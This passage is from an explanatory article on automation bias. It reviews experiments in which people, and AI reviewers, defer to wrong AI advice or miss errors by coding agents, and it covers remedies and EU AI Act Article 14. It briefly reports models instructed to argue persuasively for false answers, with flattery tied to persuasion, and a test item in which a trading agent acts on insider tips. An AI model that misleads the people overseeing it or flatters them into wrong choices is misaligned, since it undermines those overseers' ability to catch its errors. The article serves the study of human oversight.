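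Wrong advice did similar harm whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists, unlike physicians with less experience of reading X-rays, rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not protect them from its errors. Skitka found the same gap between trust and reliance in her simulator.

Participants in Kahn's aircraft survey also responded about equally to an AI and a human analyst. Thus, in the X-ray and aircraft experiments, people deferred to advice in general rather than to machines in particular. If an AI's status gave it special influence, wrong advice should have swayed people more when it was labeled as coming from an AI.

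Labels can still affect what people say they would do. In *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), participants read identical answers to medical questions under different labels. They rated the answers as less reliable, and said they were less willing to follow them, when the label mentioned AI. However, they were rating advice in a scenario and did not have to make any decisions.

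Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms the alternative. Their participants lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in people who had not seen the algorithm fail. These participants gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise.

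These results are compatible, because people tend to start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms but are quick to abandon an algorithm that visibly fails or competes with their own judgement. This pattern fits the students in Dzindolet's experiment who chose to be paid for their own answers instead of the better detector's. Because aversion depends on seeing errors, it does little to protect people from an aid whose errors they don't notice.

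### The loss of "I don't know"

Someone who is unsure can also decline to answer, which in practice might mean waiting, ordering another test or asking a colleague. In the preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) examined how a language model affects this choice. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

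The researchers chose these questions because their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered them wrongly. Some stronger models often answered most of them correctly. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to wrong answers, not how often chat assistants give them.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult the model. In a repeat that used stored answers instead of live ones, the figures were 44% and 3%. The later experiments also recorded accuracy. In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining.

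| Experiment and stakes | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the conditions without stakes, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. In the third experiment without stakes, people answered 40% of the questions wrongly without AI and 87% with it. Of the 47 extra percentage points, 30 correspond to questions that people would otherwise have declined and 17 to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. The model therefore led people to replace right answers with wrong ones, which are commission errors, as well as supplying answers where they had none.

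People with AI were more confident but less accurate than people without it. In the second experiment without stakes, people without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and were right 28% of the time. People with AI rated theirs at 76 and were right 10% of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the tool was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. Most people who have used a chat assistant have seen it answer factual questions correctly, and the participants had no reason to expect that someone had picked these questions to make it fail. Without stakes, there was also no penalty for a wrong answer, so it would be sensible to write down a plausible suggestion instead of leaving a blank.

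The conditions with money at stake partly answer this objection. With equal gains and losses, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the third experiment, people with stakes but no AI were right on about 46% of the questions they chose to answer, while people with stakes and AI were right on about 17%. Over the six questions, that works out to an average loss of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it. The stakes were tiny, and larger ones might have had more effect.

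Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful. In the third experiment, they asked for the model's answer to 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 without stakes. In the fourth, where the answer appeared automatically, stakes raised accuracy from 7% to 14%. The researchers tested no other remedy, and even with money at stake, people were far less willing to decline to answer than those without AI.

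Valerio Capraro, one of the researchers, told IBM that the behaviour looked less like using a second opinion and more like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". He contrasted this with research on human advisers, in which people usually move only partway towards the advice. That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because people can move partway towards advice when the answer is a number but not when it is the name of a vehicle. None of the five experiments gave participants the same wrong answers from a person or a reference book, so they cannot show whether people were deferring to AI or to any fluent answer.

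### An assistant that is wrong every time

Participants cannot learn to distrust a model if they never find out that its answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a model when they get feedback. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

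The assistant argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the condition. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. In some conditions, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Other students saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer without giving reasons. The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

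| Student's initial confidence | Form of advice | Feedback | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Low | Conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| High | Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| High | Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| High | Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| High | Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times. The gap between 48% and 38% could be due to chance. The students with high confidence had started with the right answer, so every switch they made was a commission error.

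Feedback helped a great deal, but not completely. Among students who were unsure of their answers, 61% still took the advice of an assistant they had just seen fail four times, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance. On a question with two options, students can find the correct answer by choosing the opposite of what an always-wrong adviser recommends, but few seem to have done this.

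The students' opinions of the assistants were more accurate than their choices. Those who received feedback on the consistently wrong assistant rated its reliability only 2.5 out of 7. Even without feedback, students in the second experiment noticed that the wrong assistant made more errors than the right one, but they relied on both equally. They may have been confident enough to reject a particular answer without concluding that the assistant was unreliable.

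Jones and colleagues told students the correct answer, which is clearer feedback than real users usually get. The physicians in Vinas's experiments could learn only from their patients' outcomes. Students who knew more about a subject were no better at resisting the assistant, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly better.

Comparing the hints with the conversations helps separate the effect of an AI's status from the effect of its arguments. The hints identified their source as an AI, while the instructions for the conversations mentioned only "an advisor" who might be wrong. Conversations persuaded 42% of the confident students, and hints only 17%. If the AI label alone carried much authority, the hints should have persuaded more students. Most of the assistant's influence came from what it wrote, including fluent arguments for false claims. Flattery in its first message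 was also correlated with persuasion, but the researchers did not vary flattery, so it may not have been the cause.

Their last experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, both talking to online participants. The advisers were other participants instructed to argue for an assigned answer. GPT-5 succeeded in 83% of conversations and the human advisers in 65%. This does not prove that people defer more to machines, because the model's messages were about four times as long and used mathematics far more often. The human advisers often did not know the subject, and made false claims in 35% of conversations even when arguing for the right answer.

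About half of the people with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, which allows a comparison closer to a label experiment. They switched answers about equally often whichever they believed (51% and 47%). These beliefs were not randomly assigned, but the result agrees with Gaube's finding for physicians.

A poor record made GPT-5 less persuasive, and the drop was larger than for human advisers. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants on the final question after four right answers, compared with 55% if it had been right only half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%. People may judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's, as research on algorithm aversion found, or the human advisers may have argued too poorly to benefit from a good record.

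All of these participants received feedback, and GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had a track record. People seem to start with high trust in a chat assistant and lower it only when they learn of errors. The experiments lasted one session and did not pay participants for accuracy, so this pattern could change with months of use or serious consequences.

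### Colleagues who think less of people who use AI

Other people's opinions can also discourage someone from using an aid. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected colleagues to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did judge AI users this way. These judgements also affected how people assessed job candidates.

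Clinicians also judge colleagues who use AI to be less skilled. In *Peer Perceptions of Clinicians Using Generative AI in Medical Decision-Making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians to rate a fictional physician's clinical skill on a seven-point scale. The physician scored 5.93 without AI, 4.99 when using it to verify a decision, and 3.79 when relying on it as the main tool for making one. The same clinicians thought AI could help make assessments accurate.

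*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) used a work task, rather than a scenario, to test whether people ignore good AI advice when relying on it could lead to a poor rating. In the study, 450 remote workers sorted images into categories with the help of AI recommendations, and an evaluator's feedback would influence whether they received more work. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, the workers followed its recommendations less often and performed worse. The additional recommendations they rejected must therefore have been right more often than wrong.

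The workers feared that relying heavily on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. This status pressure came from an evaluator and pushed them away from using the AI, whereas the Army's training pushed Patriot crews towards following their system. The direction of the pressure depends on whether the people with power over a career disapprove more of overruling the system or of relying on it. If senior doctors see using it as a sign of weakness, ignoring it is safer for a junior doctor's career, even when the system is right.

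Judging people on accuracy alone may not remove both pressures. Almog told workers that the evaluator's job was to predict how accurate they would be at the same task with the AI's help, but they still followed the AI less when the evaluator was watching. Reassuring the evaluator about the workers' good past performance did not solve the problem.

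## People checking the work of AI systems

Some people's whole job is to catch AI systems' mistakes. Companies pay raters to judge whether a model's answers are true and its actions safe. They train later models on these judgements, so an error that raters miss can affect how the next model behaves. Many programmers now review code that an AI agent has written instead of writing it themselves. Two studies from October 2026 tested people on this kind of work, and participants in both missed most of the errors.

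### Raters with and without AI help

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it, or whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. Three people judged each item in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

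In one condition, the raters worked alone. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the last, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and filled in its high-confidence answers. Raters could edit those answers, and they answered the remaining questions themselves.

The groups were right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. On average, the help seems to have made little difference. The table separates the items that each model got right by itself from those it got wrong.

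| | List of answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 65.3% | about 63.4% |
| Raters' accuracy where the model was right | about 76% alone, 84% with help | about 78% alone, 89% with help |
| Catch rate, where the model was wrong | 36.7% alone, 20.6% with help | 36.2% alone, 21.8% with help |
| Raters' overall accuracy | 62.5% alone, 61.7% with help | 62.5% alone, 64.5% with help |

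The accuracy formula, a·q1 + (1 − a)·q0, shows how the average stayed flat while the catch rate fell by more than a third. For Sonnet,

alone: 0.653 × 0.762 + 0.347 × 0.367 = 0.625

with the list: 0.653 × 0.835 + 0.347 × 0.206 = 0.617.

The list added 4.8 percentage points on the items Sonnet had right and subtracted 5.6 on those it had wrong. Gemini's help added 7.3 points and subtracted 5.3.

With a more accurate model, the raters' average accuracy would be an even worse guide to how many of the model's errors they catch. Suppose Sonnet were right on 950 of 1,000 items and the raters behaved as they did here. The list would raise their overall accuracy by about six points, but they would catch only 10 of Sonnet's 50 errors instead of the 18 they would catch without it.

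Agreeing with the model more often when it is right has some value, because it reduces false objections. With help, the raters rejected fewer safe robot plans, but they also approved more dangerous ones. On detailed unsafe plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7% when working alone to 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time when judging deception and 16% of the time when choosing the better of two replies. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they were not simply deferring to its ranking. Sonnet may have given more convincing reasons for its preferred answer, or people may tend to choose the same wrong answers as Sonnet.

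Some raters followed the model despite their doubts. In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. Three raters working alone correctly judged that the report was not deceptive. All three raters who saw Sonnet's list judged it deceptive, but they were less confident than the raters who had worked alone. The researchers picked out this one example, but it resembles the behaviour of Skitka's students, who also followed an aid they did not fully trust.

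### Why the comparison is not causal

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational and do not establish what effect the help had. They ran the three conditions as separate studies and cannot confirm from their records that people were assigned to them at random. Only 11 people made all the unaided judgements of robot plans, so a few unusually careful raters could explain some of the drop there.

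The help raters saw could also differ from the answer the researchers counted as the model's own. On one set of factual questions, the models could search the web when tested alone but not when helping raters. The groups' accuracy on those questions fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's list, probably in part because the list was worse than the answers Sonnet gave when tested alone.

Most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on questions about culture initially came from a data-processing error. The program that read the raters' answers discarded about a quarter of the unaided answers to these questions, but almost none of the answers from raters who had Gemini's help. The researchers then corrected the error.

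With both kinds of help, the aided raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. This is still hard to explain without some influence from the models, because raters who were simply less skilled would probably have done worse on every kind of item. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size. The sizes also come from unusually hard material, because the researchers chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70%.

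### Programmers supervising a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build six small functions with a coding agent. In each of two rounds, the agent wrote one correct solution, one that visibly failed a set of automatic checks, and one with a hidden defect that passed them. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

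In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero.

Participants resolved the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Success rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so a different set of tasks could have produced quite different totals.

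Between the rounds, participants saw how their first solutions had performed. They went beyond the automatic checks about as often in the second round as in the first (91% of tasks, compared with about 92%), but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Every participant received the feedback, so the improvement could also have come from practice.

Participants who rated themselves better at Python resolved more defects. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the six beginners 17%. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were so few beginners and advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is plausible because a person can use an agent for months without learning to spot its mistakes if nobody points out the ones they missed.

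Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unresolved, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results did not significantly lower their confidence in the second round. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although part of this gap is presumably the time spent repairing the code.

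All the participants worked with the agent, so the study cannot show how many mistakes they would have made writing the code themselves. They also had little at stake. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more carefully otherwise.

### Omission or commission

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in every task with a hidden defect. The 43 failures divide as follows.

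| How the check failed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but mostly in a generic way, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one the code violated | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

If we classify errors by what the person had seen, the 34 failures in the first three rows are omission errors, because these participants never saw evidence that the code was wrong and no warning appeared on the screen. Most of them did check the code, but with checks that could not have exposed the defect.

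The five participants who produced the evidence but did not recognise it are harder to classify. They may have looked at the result without understanding it, as some of the Berlin students did, or they may have noticed something odd and dismissed it. Only dismissing it would clearly be a commission error. The last four failures are neither omission nor commission errors, because these participants noticed the problem but lacked the skill or patience to solve it.

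A researcher could also count all 43 as commission errors, because each participant accepted code that was wrong. Omission and commission errors are harder to tell apart with a coding agent than with an alarm, because the agent's output is both its recommendation and the thing that needs checking. A pass from the automatic checks makes this even harder, because it falsely indicates that everything is normal.

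The errors that aided raters made in Shi's study are closer to commission errors, since these raters had both the wrong answer and the material that contradicted it. But some may have barely read that material. On one conversation, a rater with Sonnet's list finished in nine seconds, while the raters working alone took 22 to 50 seconds.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think when they might otherwise accept an answer automatically. The best-known version asks them to decide before they see the AI's advice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to building and running coding agents, reports that forcing functions reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, while explanations did not reduce it. The reduction was mainly in commission errors, because the experiments measured how often people accepted wrong recommendations.

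Deciding before seeing the aid's output could also reduce omission errors, because people would have to look at the evidence before the lack of a warning could reassure them. This is an inference from how omission errors arise, not an experimental result.

Deciding on an answer before consulting a persuasive assistant offers limited protection against being misled, since many students in Jones's study gave up right answers they had been confident in. People who decide first may also ignore good advice, as students in Dzindolet's study did.

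The procedure also takes time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a required field, and that a forced pause combined with an impossible deadline may leave less time for the cases that matter most. To fully decide first, a programmer would have to write the code before seeing the agent's version, which would remove most of the reason to use an agent. A less laborious way would be to write a test for each requirement before reading the agent's code. Neither of the October studies tried this, although Shi and colleagues recommend testing decide-first procedures on wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence.

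### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Explanations help people catch errors only if they make the errors easier to see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an earlier study by Rishub Jain and colleagues, tested several ways of helping raters check facts. Raters tended to over-rely on the AI when they saw its verdict with its evidence and reasoning. According to Shi and colleagues, whose project Jain also led, raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence without the verdict.

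Withholding the AI's verdict reduces commission errors because raters have no conclusion to copy and must reach their own from the evidence, which is more work. It doesn't reveal evidence the AI failed to find, so raters who read only the AI's selection can still make omission errors.

An explanation can also lead a person step by step to the wrong answer. In Shi's study, Gemini helped raters compare two replies to a worried writer by asking which one better validated the writer's feelings, and filled in its own preference at each step. All three raters chose the reply Gemini favoured, whereas three raters working alone had chosen the other. The raters Gemini helped took longer, so they may have felt they had thought the matter through.

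The evidence on displaying an AI's uncertainty is mixed. Raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* also over-relied on the AI's verdict when it came with a confidence score. The analysis covered statements on which the AI's confidence was at most 62%, where the raters had the most reason to doubt it. Physicians did better when they saw traffic-light signals next to ChatGPT's recommendations, but those signals came with other information and did not depend on one model's estimate of its own reliability.

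A model's confidence in its own answers separates right from wrong only moderately well. In Shi's data, Sonnet stated higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. The figure for Gemini was 68%, and guessing would give 50%. A rater who looks hard only at low-confidence answers will therefore miss many errors. Such a rater is less likely to make commission errors on those answers, but could be more likely to make them on the rest.

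### Inserted test errors

An employer could mix known errors into the work a reviewer checks and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security and software testing use similar methods. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends these planted errors, which it calls canaries, to reveal failures that would otherwise stay hidden. It also suggests watching whether reviewers approve work faster and faster without rejecting more of it. It reports no trial of whether canaries improve people's checking.

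Some indirect evidence suggests that inserted errors might make people more alert. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. If seeing a failure makes people more alert for only one task, inserted errors would have to be frequent to work. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. The Berlin students who saw one early failure kept checking more thoroughly for a whole session, so alertness may last longer in other settings.

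Measuring a reviewer's catch rate also requires inserting many errors. If a reviewer catches about half of them, an employer would need to insert roughly 100 to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points. The inserted errors must resemble the AI's real ones, or reviewers will learn to catch only the inserted kind.

Frequent errors may put people off using the AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by a diagram tool, then asked what they would pay for a chance to earn 50 cents with it. The average bid was 27 cents when one of the ten attempts failed and 21 cents when five did. An employer could reduce this effect by telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted.

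### Cheaper verification

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which describes three user studies, reports that people missed small but important errors when they had to read a long record of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

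The interface therefore saved time without clearly reducing omission or commission errors. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is also harmful, because a reviewer who feels surer of a wrong decision is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

Dissanayake's results suggest why making checks easier may not be enough. Participants went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, so few were avoiding the effort of checking. But they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 tasks. A check's value depends on how many errors it exposes as well as how much effort it takes. For a coding agent, a list of untested requirements might therefore help more than a faster way to rerun tests that have already passed. Dissanayake and colleagues propose something similar but did not test it.

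### AI reviewers and their tools

AI reviewers can also defer to their tools, so having a second AI system check the first may not avoid these problems. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models notes from an analysis program and asked them to find security flaws in computer code. Some notes wrongly described a safety check as present, and others wrongly described one as missing. The researchers compared each false note with a true note about the same part of the code, in 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations.

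False assurances misled several models. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. The researchers later tested seven models, and four of them lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on sound code from 67% to 79%. The model usually looked for the check and found it after an alarm, whereas it more often just repeated the claim after an assurance.

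The failures after false assurances resemble the omission errors that people make when an aid reports "all normal". The main cause was not an inability to find the mistakes. When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. In its ordinary audits, it disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. The pattern varied between models, and one disputed assurances more often than alarms.

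Over-trust also makes an AI reviewer check less. In an experiment described in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written financial briefs and could look up figures in the companies' statements. When the researchers told it that 3% of the figures were wrong, although the true rate was 30%, it made an average of 7.2 fewer look-ups per draft. The researchers changed only the stated error rate, which isolates the effect of belief better than most of the research on people does. *Counting the Bandages* cautions that the result is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

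Liu and Gao also tested remedies. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of code, but by only about 8 on new code, which could be due to chance. Having the model give a verdict before it saw the notes raised accuracy by only 5 points. The most reliable remedy was to check each note in a separate step and then show the model which notes the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did no harm when the notes were true, but it doubled the number of calls to the model. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

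Even an AI reviewer that checks everything may make the same mistakes as the first system. In Shi's data, whether Sonnet answered correctly had a correlation of 0.60 with whether Gemini did, compared with 0.41 between either model and unaided people. On seven of the eight sets of tasks, unaided people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

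It is hard to know when to believe the person. Always picking the right source between Sonnet and unaided raters would give 78.0% accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources. Even the best selection rule in each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better source throughout.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that help to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or support the police. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

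The article names automation bias. It requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the system's output automatically or too much, especially when the system recommends decisions to people. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the article's duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law.

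The evidence suggests that awareness alone will not be enough to prevent these errors. Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced only their commission errors, and similar training made no difference to professional aircrews. Dissanayake's participants knew that the automatic checks were incomplete and still missed most of the hidden defects. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said they knowingly accepted unchecked output and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised only after something went wrong that they had stopped checking.

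To spot a wrong output, an overseer needs knowledge of the subject and evidence that could expose the error, and awareness of automation bias provides neither. The research therefore supports the EU AI Act's requirements that overseers be competent and understand the system's limits more than its requirement that they be aware of automation bias. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could train them, warn them about automation bias and give them a stop button without finding out how many errors they catch.

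For systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition in public places, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each independently caught 40% of false matches, the two would catch 64% between them. Skitka's pairs of students caught no more errors than individuals did, but they watched the same screen together. Separate confirmation should work better if the second person does not know what the first decided. However, both people see the same match from the same system, and if it misleads them in the same way, the second check will add much less.
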